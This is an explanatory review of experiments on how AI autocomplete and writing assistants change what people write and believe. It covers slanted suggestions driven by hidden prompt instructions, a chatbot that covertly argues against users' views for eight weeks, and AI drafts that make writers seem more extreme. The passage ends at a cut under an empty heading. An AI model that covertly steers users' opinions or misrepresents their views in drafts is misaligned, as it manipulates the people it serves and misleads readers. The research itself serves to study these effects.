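"Finds you well" was among the most frequent suggestions for the leave email. Few people have decided how they want to open such an email, and readers learn almost nothing from the phrase, so for most people accepting it saves typing and does no harm. But if an employee had been about to write "I'm sorry to ask in the middle of the audit", the stock greeting would have replaced an apology that the boss might have cared about, and the log would show the same acceptance in both cases.

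A common phrase makes the text less faithful when it removes something the user meant to include. It does no harm if the user had no view on the point, or if their own wording would have told the reader the same thing. Unlikely words carry more information than likely ones. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about ten bits, compared with one bit for a word with a probability of one half. Losing one unpredictable word from a caption can therefore remove more information than the word count suggests. The loss may still not matter, since "green" is useful only to a reader who has some reason to care about the colour of the court.

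Tone can be part of the message too. In Sakai and colleagues' example of a request for last-minute leave, the employee using the direct draft tells the boss that missing a friend's wedding "is truly not an option for me", while the employee using the deferential draft writes "I humbly ask for your permission". Both drafts request three days off, but an employee who wanted to ask and accepted the direct one has sent something closer to an ultimatum.

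Conventional wording is sometimes what a writer wants. Arnold and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a bias towards the customary language of a field could help newcomers and people writing in a second language. An Indian applicant to an American company might be glad to sound American. Agarwal and colleagues did not record what their participants wanted to write before the suggestions appeared, so a more Western essay may still be faithful to what its writer intended. A writer's satisfaction does not show that the text is faithful, because people may like suggestions that change what they write. Writers in the restaurant experiment commented more favourably on the suggestions that pushed their reviews in a positive direction, and one said, "They definitely make my writing more generic, but I don't mind that."

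Accepted suggestions can also make a body of writing less informative, even when each message matches what its author meant. If a thousand people writing about Diwali accept the same sentence about family gatherings, it may be true for each of them, but someone who reads all thousand essays will learn less about Diwali than if each writer had described what their own family does. Checking each message against its author's intent would not reveal this.

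These experiments probably understate the effect on people who can only accept or reject. When Agarwal and colleagues' participants turned down a suggestion, 99.4% of the time they did so by continuing to type, which someone limited to accepting or rejecting can't do. They also had to type at least one character after each acceptance. Hohenstein and colleagues excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked on suggested replies, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants received a warning if they took more than 90% of a story's words from suggestions. These are reasonable precautions against people rushing through a task for money, but they limit or remove the behaviour closest to that of someone who has no other way to write. A phone user who notices that "green" is missing from a caption can delete "tennis" and type the word, while someone limited to yes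 and no has to reject the caption and hope that the next one mentions the colour.

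## Autocomplete that favours one opinion

The keyboards and email programs in the previous section suggested whatever wording was most common. An autocomplete tool can also favour one side of an argument, because someone configured it to or because its training data lean that way. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues call the possible result latent persuasion, a shift in what people write or think because a writing tool offers some views more often than others.

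In ordinary persuasion, someone composes a message to convince an audience, and the audience can usually tell. Latent persuasion instead makes a particular opinion easier to state, much as a default on a form makes one choice easier than the rest. A tool's leaning is harder to see than a default, because it shows only across many suggestions and each user gets different ones.

Everyone in the autocomplete experiments below could type freely and ignore the suggestions. In the chatbot experiment that tests how far the results extend, people wrote their own messages and had nothing to accept or reject.

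### Replying to a post about social media

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 people wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, in favour of the view that social media is good for society (508 people) or bad for it (491 people). A suggestion of at least two sentences appeared about a second and a half after a writer paused. Writers could accept it word by word, ask for another, or keep typing.

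The slant came from hidden instructions. The software added a request above the writer's text, before sending it to the model, to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. In early trials this wasn't enough, because the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side. So the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on the chosen side. In a sample rated by judges, 86% of the sentences that the model wrote in full supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model only finished a sentence that the writer had started, 62% supported the intended side.

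Five hundred judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. In the unaided posts, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that writers with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side (2.04 times for the positive assistant and 2.0 for the critical one). These figures come from a logistic regression, which compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises 28% to about 44% and 38% to about 55%, so the share of sentences less than doubles.

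On average, writers composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote 25% jointly with the model, and accepted 11.5% whole. About a quarter of the writers accepted nothing, and a tenth took more than three-quarters of their post from the model.

Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the control group's posts show roughly what the other groups would have written unaided. If positive sentences rose from 28% to 44%, at least 16 in every 100 sentences took a different position from the one their writers would otherwise have taken. People accepted too few whole sentences to account for that, so some of the shift must be in sentences they wrote partly or entirely themselves.

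Haste may explain some of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), an assistant moved posts by 0.29 on average. Posts that took less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38, and those that took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. But people who accept whole sentences also finish sooner, so the difference could come from relying heavily on the assistant rather than from being in a hurry. The effect still remained among people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

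### What the writers believed afterwards

After the writing task, participants answered a survey question about whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had written with the positive assistant. The positive assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small. A person picked at random from the positive-assistant group would hold a more favourable view than a person picked at random from the control group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the opinions.

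Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating a view might have made participants stick to it. Instead, they asked at the end what people had thought beforehand. The assistants shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, probably because some people misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one. This weakens comparisons between people who agreed with the assistant and people who didn't, such as the finding that those who agreed accepted more of what it suggested. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned. Like Wu's swap experiment, the result also suggests that people can be wrong about what they thought earlier.

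Few participants recognised that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced (10% of those who agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed). Yet those who disagreed were less likely to think that it had affected their argument (about 20%, against 34% of those who agreed). People who spot a slant may assume that spotting it has protected them. When asked what the study was about, only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result.

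### Recording opinions in advance

Several of the same researchers closed this gap with two experiments on 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

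In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them with the Tab key. A third group wrote without autocomplete but first read a fixed list of the AI's arguments. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the control group. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

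The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with "the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth ...". People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while the control group did not. So the effect isn't limited to a soft topic like social media and doesn't depend on people remembering what they used to think.

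About 30% of those with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. If they hadn't, the other 70% would have had to shift by about 0.7 points to produce an average of half a point. Comparing those who accepted nothing with the control group is less secure than the main comparison, because people decided for themselves whether to accept anything, but the resulting bias may well make the shift look smaller than it was. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's position than the average person in the control group. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, is cautious about the finding, telling Dolan that mere exposure "may be enough".

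If reading a suggestion is enough to influence someone, rejecting it keeps the words out of the message but doesn't undo the influence. This matters more for people who can only accept or reject, because they have to read every suggestion to answer it.

### Warnings before and after

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. According to Science News, one version resembled the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Williams-Ceci had expected the advance warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

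A reader warned about misinformation can look for false claims. But the Eighth Amendment argument against the death penalty is a real argument that many lawyers make, and a participant who checked it would find nothing wrong with it. The bias lay in leaving out arguments for the other side, and a warning doesn't supply them. Telling participants afterwards comes too late, because they already have an essay full of reasons for the view, some in their own words, and learning that the assistant was biased doesn't make those reasons any worse.

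Warnings may work better in other settings. Gao and colleagues' chart of an AI's values made people rely less on its suggestions, but they did not test whether it protected anyone's opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite research in which chatbots were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased, and other work in which a brief lesson about AI helped people resist them. People who have been warned know what to be careful about when a chatbot is recognisably making a case, but autocomplete offers to finish their own sentence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear alongside each biased suggestion to have any effect.

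### How a suggested idea becomes the writer's own

*Reactive Writers*, whose authors include Jakesch, explains how a suggestion can influence someone who never accepts it. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed each of them over a replay of the session, pausing it wherever a suggestion had appeared. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. This analysis adds detail to the 2023 result but, because it uses data from the same experiment, is not an independent test of it.

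The process begins when a suggestion captures the writer's attention. People pause to think, and in these sessions a pause brought up the next suggestion. One participant, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." He began typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Judging from the logs, reading suggestions probably took a lot of time. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. For the control group, the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared, and the total was 72 seconds.

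Next, the writer decides whether to include the suggestion. Most interviewees asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is much easier than working out their own opinion of social media. Good prose made them more likely to accept it, and some took polished sentences as a sign of expertise. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". He was right that problems such as fake news and harassment are real, but so are many of the benefits he had meant to mention and didn't. Two participants came to trust the assistant enough to press Tab without reading to the end of the sentence.

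Writers then personalise the suggestion by shortening it, changing "however" to "but", or adding an example from their own lives. One participant accepted a general claim that social media connects people around the world, then felt a need to explain why he had said so, so he wrote about his own experience. He also deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because he wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. That was a meaningful correction, but he was still correcting the assistant's sentence. A reader of the finished post might reasonably take the personal details as evidence that the whole argument was the writer's.

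Even people who rejected suggestions could end up writing about them. One interviewee disliked the assistant's praise of social media so much that he argued against it point by point. His post expressed his opinion, but its topics came from the assistant, and he might have emphasised quite different things without it.

The researchers sorted the text and the suggestions into 20 topics to see how common this was. When a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that it appeared in the text the writer had typed were 1.65 times as high. Suppose 20% of people would mention loneliness without any suggestion about it (using the same figure for the whole post and the typed text is a simplification). If the link were entirely causal, a suggestion would raise that to 50% for the whole post and 29% for the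 typed text. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it in the post, of which the writer had typed 1.95. So around 44% of the additional words would count as the writer's own in a log that tracks only acceptances.

The link is probably not entirely causal, and *Reactive Writers* doesn't present it as such. The assistant continued whatever people had already written, so someone who started a sentence about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. The analysis would count this the same way as a suggestion that gave someone the idea. The interviews show that suggestions did give some people ideas, and one participant said he would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech by himself, but they can't show how much of the 1.65 comes from such cases. A cleaner test would compare only the text people wrote themselves across the groups assigned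 to the positive and critical assistants, since random assignment determined which topics each group saw most.

Nearly all the interviewees felt in control, because they could reject or change anything. One noticed that he had drifted from his neutral starting point and was comfortable with it, since he could have taken the text back. But although he could reject any sentence, he had no say in which ones the assistant offered him.

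### Why opinions move

Writing with a slanted assistant could change someone's mind in several ways, and we can't tell from the experiments so far which matters most. The explanations lead to different predictions for people who read the same arguments as a list, and for people who see suggestions but accept none.

| Explanation | How the opinion changes | People who read a list | People who accept nothing |
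|---|---|---|---|
| New information | The writer learns a reason they hadn't considered | Should move as much | Should move |
| Self-perception | The writer infers their opinion from what they wrote | Should move little | Should move only if their own words lean that way |
| Cognitive dissonance | The writer feels uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and changes their opinion to fit | Should move little | Should move only if their own words lean that way |
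| Biased scanning | One side's arguments come to mind more easily | Should move, but less if they think about the list less | Should move |

The list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, and people who accepted no suggestions seem to have shifted their views anyway. Biased scanning predicts both results most directly. New information predicts the second result but has trouble explaining the first, and *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison changed several things at once. People read the list before they started and could skim it, while autocomplete gave them each argument when they were looking for something to say, so they may have learned more from autocomplete.

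Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the assistant influenced people by giving them new information. If its arguments had convinced people, its influence should have grown as they wrote, but their posts leaned its way from the first sentence. This is good evidence about how the posts came to lean. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because accepted words can tilt a first sentence before the writer has changed their mind, and the researchers measured opinions only at the end. They also considered whether people went along with the assistant to meet its expectations, as they might with a person. Participants credited it with expertise, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to it.

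Research that didn't involve AI helps in judging the two explanations that depend on writing. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had students in 39 laboratories write arguments for an unpopular policy at their university, in most places higher tuition fees. Some students were reminded that they could refuse, and others were simply told to write. A third group wrote about other policies. Dissonance theory has traditionally held that people change their minds only when they feel they chose to write, because otherwise they can blame the instruction. Students who were reminded that they could refuse moved 1.00 points towards the policy, compared with 0.97 for those who were simply told to write and 0.47 for those who wrote about other policies.

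Writing one-sided arguments shifts opinions by about 0.3 standard deviations more than writing about something else, and whether students felt they had chosen to write them made no difference. Students who argued against their own view did feel more uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts, but the most uncomfortable among them ended up less favourable to the policy, which does not fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues do not reject the theory on this basis, because they had not designed the study to examine feelings. They also think the discomfort counts against self-perception theory, but it may not, since people could feel uncomfortable and still infer their opinions from what they had written.

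Vaidis and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the students persuaded themselves by spending several minutes thinking of reasons for one side. This is close to biased scanning, and it fits the interviews in *Reactive Writers* much better than dissonance does. The interviewees accepted suggestions because they agreed with them, so most had no conflict to resolve, and they then added their own examples. Self-perception might still contribute when someone has no firm opinion and sees a critical post under their own name.

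The explanations have different implications for someone who can only accept or reject suggestions. If opinions shift because people elaborate on a suggestion in their own words, this user may be less affected than the participants were, since they can't elaborate in writing. If opinions shift because one side's arguments keep coming to mind, they may be more affected, since they have to read and judge every suggestion. The experiments didn't include such users, so either could be true.

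### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

All of these participants wrote about a topic researchers had assigned and answered questions about it soon afterwards. Velez and colleagues tested slanted AI in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for twelve weeks, with the first four weeks for getting used to it. During the last eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers instructed it to do so only in passing, when a conversation turned to something like jobs or money. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

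The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those would be changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening for it. The chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to see it, and after five weeks they added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. Among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings encountered more arguments,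 but their opinions shifted no more than other people's. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat, and some of the effect may have faded before the final survey.

A smaller test within the same study more closely resembles the autocomplete experiments. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly positive about it for some and balanced for others. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, not far from the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found on the same subject. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101. Slanted AI therefore moves opinions modestly when people have already been directed to the topic, and some of the change lasts for at least a few weeks. The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects, so this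 is the best available hint that those effects might last too.

Autocomplete, like a chatbot, has few opportunities to influence opinions. A tool slanted against the death penalty would have no occasion to suggest that view in an email to a plumber. Suppose that slanted autocomplete moves people by 0.2 standard deviations when they write about an issue, and that one user in twenty writes about it in a given month. The average effect across all users would be 0.01 standard deviations. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three autocomplete studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result of an election. That may be true, but it is unclear how many undecided voters would write about the election with a slanted tool shortly before it. Velez and colleagues also accept that even the small effect they found could matter in a close race.

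When autocomplete does get a chance to suggest an opinion, it has advantages that a chatbot lacks. A chatbot adds its remark about UBI to an answer about something else, and the user can skip it. Autocomplete puts the argument in the middle of the user's sentence, just when they are deciding what to say, and they have to accept or reject it. If they accept it, they have stated the opinion themselves and may go on to defend it. So 0.034 is probably too low an estimate for people who write about a political topic with slanted autocomplete. The half-point shift in the laboratory is certainly too high an estimate across everyone who has autocomplete switched on.

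Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, users of the covert one rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. We don't know whether slant is harder to notice in autocomplete. Few of Jakesch's participants noticed it, but his control group had no assistant to rate, so we can't tell how many people would have called a neutral one unbalanced. An outsider could detect either kind of slant more reliably than users can, by sending the system the same unfinished sentences or questions many times and counting how often it takes each side.

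### A changed text and a changed mind

A change in the text matters to readers even if the writer's opinion stays the same. Suppose half the people on a forum reply to the social media question with the positive assistant and half reply unaided. Based on the figures above, about 36% of all sentences would say that social media is good for society, compared with 28% if everyone had written alone. Someone who read the forum to find out what people think would get the wrong answer, even if no writer had changed their mind. By contrast, what Velez's participants read in their chats reached other people only if the participants chose to repeat it.

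The effect on the text would probably be larger for people who can only accept or reject suggestions. When the model completed a sentence the writer had begun, 62% of its completions supported the favoured opinion, compared with 86% when it wrote the whole sentence. Without the second hidden instruction, it also tended to follow writers who argued firmly against that opinion. Someone who can't type can't begin a sentence or make such an argument, so the model continues from its own earlier suggestions, which already favour the opinion. At most 6% of its complete sentences took the other side, so a user who wanted to disagree would have to go through about 17 suggestions, on average, to find one that did. A user who wanted to say something balanced would have to go through 12 or 13.

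Changes of mind are harder to judge. Suppose a woman who thinks social media does about as much good as harm uses the critical assistant to write a reply, and posts it even though it mentions only the harm. If she still holds her original opinion, she may notice on rereading that the post doesn't sound like her, and she can fix it. But if her opinion has changed to match the post, she will find nothing wrong with it, even though it isn't what she wanted to say when she started writing. Asking her whether the post reflects her views would then fail to reveal the assistant's influence.

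It is fine to change one's mind while writing, and many people write partly to find out what they think. A friend might have made the same points and convinced her just as thoroughly. But she would have known that the points came from a friend who dislikes social media, and she could have asked what someone on the other side would say. Most people in these experiments thought the suggestions they saw were balanced.

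## AI drafts that writers approve as their own opinion

Many people now give an AI a rough idea, read its draft and send it under their own name. Before sending, they can correct any sentence that misstates their meaning. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, tested how well this review prevents distortion. They compared the impression readers got of a writer from an approved AI draft with the one other readers got from the same writer's own paragraph, and defined distortion as a systematic difference between the two.

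All the writers in these experiments had a keyboard and had finished a paragraph of their own before the AI draft appeared. They could edit the draft freely or reject it and keep their own, so their position was very different from that of someone who can only accept or reject.

### Two paragraphs from each writer

The main study had 1,501 writers, recruited to match the UK population in age, gender and race. Each wrote about three political propositions drawn at random from a pool of 100, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens". For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave one of these three inputs to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, which wrote its own paragraph.

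Writers then had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and say whether they would rather use that paragraph or their own to explain their opinion to someone. They edited only 23% of the 4,503 drafts, and most of those edits were small. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest.

Writers approved 77% of the drafts unchanged. Because editing was easy, their approval should be fairly good evidence that these drafts matched their opinions. If they did, readers should have formed much the same impression of a writer from either paragraph.

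Röttger and colleagues recruited 10,017 other people to read the paragraphs. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 questions about the quality of the writing and the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and background. Readers didn't know who had written a paragraph, and nobody mentioned AI. The main comparison counts any edits as part of the AI version. It leaves out cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would probably never have sent those AI drafts.

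### How readers saw the writers

All 29 ratings changed. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.3 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.4 points more confident. Readers found the AI text about 9 points clearer and 23 points more informative. They also thought the writers were friendlier, more hopeful and less angry.

The AI versions also made writers seem better educated, richer and more likely to be native speakers of English. The odds that a reader put the writer in a higher education category were about five times as high as with the writer's own paragraph. For example, if half the readers of the writer's own paragraph thought the writer had a degree, about 83% of those who read the AI version would think so.

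For any one writer, some of these changes are small. Confidence rises by about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings for human paragraphs, and a friend who read both versions might not notice. But the errors are in the same direction, so someone who reads a hundred approved drafts will think the public is more confident than it is.

Readers also had more trouble telling writers apart. Ratings varied less for the AI versions than for the human paragraphs on 22 of the 29 questions. The standard deviation of confidence ratings was 24.1 for the human paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI versions, so hesitant and certain writers looked more similar.

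### How much the writer supplied

The distortion depended on what input the model was given. The table shows the average size of the change, in either direction, across the 20 ratings on a 0-to-100 scale.

| What the model received | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| The agreement rating only | 10.2 points |
| The bullet points | 9.8 points |
| The full paragraph, with a request to improve it | 5.9 points |
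| The full paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.5 points |

A model given only a score, such as "70 out of 100", has to invent every reason in the paragraph. Bullet points supply the reasons but reduced the average distortion by only 4%. Giving the model the writer's full paragraph reduced it by roughly half, probably because the paragraph also shows how the writer expresses doubt and how much weight each reason gets. Even then, asking the model to "improve" the paragraph caused more distortion than asking it to "rewrite" it, perhaps because "improve" suggests making the case stronger.

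These averages cover everything from clarity to anger. The effect on extremity followed a different pattern and was largest when the model received bullet points. Röttger and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that bullet points can leave out the writer's doubts. Someone who rates their support for compulsory vaccination at 60 out of 100 may list only two reasons in favour. The model then has two arguments for the policy and no sign of those doubts, so it argues for the policy without reservation. A rating of 60 would at least have shown that the support was lukewarm.

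This is a concern for people who write slowly, although the study did not include them as a separate group. Someone who produces two words a minute is much more likely to give a communication aid a few keywords than a full paragraph. That kind of input led to the most distortion, and correcting the resulting draft would take them longer than it took the writers in the study.

Using a different model would have made little difference. The average distortion was 8.4 points for Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek.

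### Which distortions writers objected to

Röttger and colleagues asked the writers to rate each kind of change from 0 (strongly opposed) to 100 (strongly in favour), with 50 as ambivalent. Writers were happy for AI to make their writing seem clearer (80.8), more informative (72.5) and more relevant (71.7). They did not want it to make their political opinions seem more extreme (35.0), and generally disliked changes to how readers saw their emotions or background.

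The changes people liked best tended to be the largest, with a correlation of 0.67 between tolerance and the size of the effect. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions probably arose because developers train models to produce text that people rate highly, and the correlation fits that explanation.

The paper describes a tension between what writers said they wanted and what they approved. But a writer who objects to looking more extreme can approve a draft that has this effect without being inconsistent, because writers never see how readers respond. The question about tolerance also asked about AI writing assistance as a whole, and nobody showed the writers how readers had rated their own two paragraphs.

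### Warnings

Writers may have approved distorted drafts only because they didn't know that AI distorts opinions, so a second study tested whether telling them would help. In it, 669 new writers went through the same procedure, and most had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing and again before choosing. Some notices warned that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some mentioned benefits such as clearer writing, and some did both.

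None of the notices reliably changed how often writers edited the AI draft or preferred it. Without a notice, writers edited 23.1% of the drafts and preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people prefer AI text.

The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the notice described a general tendency without showing writers whether it affected their own draft or which sentence to change. A writer could believe the warning, reread the paragraph, find nothing that sounded extreme and reasonably approve it. Fewer than 200 writers received each notice, so the experiment could also have missed a drop of around five percentage points in preference. A notice reading "readers will probably place you at 78, and you rated yourself 60" might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

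### Asking the model to preserve the writer's position

Another possible remedy is to instruct the model not to distort the writer's position. Röttger and colleagues tested this in a third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, by adding 113 words to the prompt for some of the drafts. They also told the model that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this. The added instructions did not reliably reduce the effect (p = 0.08).

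Other research has found that such instructions have limited effect. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) reports that tools for polishing social media posts shifted the posts' positions even when instructed not to. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that some changes remained in AI rewrites of personal stories when the instructions were to preserve the writer's voice. The rewrites still used words such as "because" less often than the originals and recounted events from a greater distance.

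Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured the problem without human writers. They told a model to argue one of five positions on a proposition, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", then had the same model judge in a separate call which position the argument expressed. Across 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 identified the assigned position 99.6% of the time when it was "agree strongly", but only 14.7% of the time when it was "agree". It judged about 82% of the arguments written for moderate positions to express the strong version of the same view.

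Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work against the intended position helped only slightly. When it checked as an impartial reviewer and with more computation for reasoning, the share of moderate positions that came out as strong fell to about 30%. This suggests that better instructions could do more with newer models than they did in Röttger's experiment. But the same change made neutral positions harder to recover. The second call also received the instruction to check, so some of the gain may have come from better reading.

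The 82% may also overstate what human readers would see. Nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on one proposition. When GPT-5.4 had argued for plain "disagree", the majority label was never "disagree strongly", although the model consistently chose that label. Röttger's human readers still saw the AI drafts as more extreme, so misreading by the model can't be the whole explanation.

### Choosing the least distorting draft

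The remedy that worked was reranking, which chooses among several of the model's drafts without changing the model. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models, programs that predict how people will rate something. One predicts where readers will place a finished paragraph on the scale from 0 to 100. The other uses a writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the paragraph the writer would have written unaided.

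The AI then produced two sets of five drafts, and the system compared how far each prediction was from the neutral midpoint of 50:

δ = |predicted position of the draft − 50| − |predicted position of the writer's own text − 50|

A positive δ means the draft looks more extreme than the writer's own text would, and a negative δ means it looks more moderate. The system multiplied the size of the error by 0.688 if the draft was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate. These weights were proportional to the share of writers who had objected to each kind of error. The system then chose the draft with the lowest score.

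Suppose readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 62, which is 12 points from the middle. A draft at 68 is 6 points too extreme and scores 4.1, while a draft at 54 is 8 points too moderate and scores 3.6. The system would choose the second draft because its score is lower, even though its error is larger. The formula also ignores which side of the argument a draft is on, so a draft at 38, which is 12 points from the middle on the opposite side, would get a perfect score. A model given supportive bullet points is unlikely to write such a draft, but a version for general use should rule it out.

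Without intervention, the drafts in this study made writers look 7.4 points more extreme. Reranking reduced this to 3.4 points, a cut of 54.6%. The 7.4-point effect was larger than the effect in the main study, probably because all of these drafts started from bullet points.

Writers liked the more faithful drafts less. They preferred the AI text to their own in 58.9% of cases without intervention and in 48.8% with reranking, which produced the more faithful drafts. If a company chose between the two versions by how often users approve the draft, it would keep the one that misrepresents them more. A system trained on those approvals would also learn to write less faithful drafts.

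### Why the wanted and unwanted changes come together

Reranking targeted only extremity, but it also reduced changes that writers wanted. It shrank the increase in perceived confidence by 27.3%, in clarity by 26.9% and in apparent knowledge by 16.7%. Röttger and colleagues think this probably explains why fewer writers preferred the reranked drafts.

Readers tended to see more extreme writers as more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Reranking reduced the AI's effect more on ratings that were more strongly correlated with extremity. A single change of wording can produce several of these effects. Suppose someone writes "I suppose compulsory vaccination might save lives, though I don't like forcing people", and the AI turns it into "Compulsory vaccination would save lives". The new sentence is clearer and makes the writer sound more confident.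 It also makes the writer sound more extreme, because the hesitant wording that the AI removed also expressed the writer's reservations.

Writers can state a moderate opinion clearly and confidently. "I support compulsory vaccination, but only just, because I dislike forcing people" is easy to understand and makes clear how weak the support is. The correlation of 0.60 between extremity and confidence means that they share only 36% of their variation, so it should be possible to find drafts like this one. The reranking system didn't favor them because it scored only extremity. A system that also rewarded clarity might lose fewer users, though Röttger and colleagues didn't test one and expect the conflict to be hard to resolve completely.

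Part of the drop in preference may be unavoidable. Reranking chooses the draft that will give readers roughly the same idea of the writer's position as the writer's own paragraph would. The closer the match, the less the draft offers someone who has already written a paragraph. Someone who has written nothing might value the same draft much more.

### Effects on trust and persuasion

Two more studies tested whether the distortions change how readers behave. Both used drafts that started from bullet points and excluded those whose writers preferred their own paragraph. Röttger and colleagues selected the 200 pairs in which the AI version had changed readers' ratings most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

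In the first experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. They read a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of it to send to the author. They were told that the researchers would triple the amount and that the author could return some of it. There was actually no live author, and everyone got back one and a half times what they had sent. In the second experiment, 7,996 people gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it.

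Readers trusted AI-assisted writers substantially more, and AI text persuaded them more when it was more distorting. The two paragraphs in each pair came from the same person, so the extra trust, which was measured in money, can't reflect a real difference in how trustworthy the writers were.

It is less clear whether misrepresentation caused these effects. The ranking of pairs averaged changes across 20 ratings, and informativeness changed far more than extremity. Many "high-distortion" pairs may therefore consist of a thin paragraph by the writer and a much fuller one by the AI, and readers may simply have responded to better arguments. Researchers could test this by comparing drafts that are equally clear and informative but differ in how accurately they convey the writer's position.

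Small effects could still matter on social media, where one person's post influences the next. In simulations of social networks described by the Oxford Internet Institute, small AI edits to posts accumulated over millions of interactions and moved public opinion.

### Whether the drafts expressed writers' opinions better

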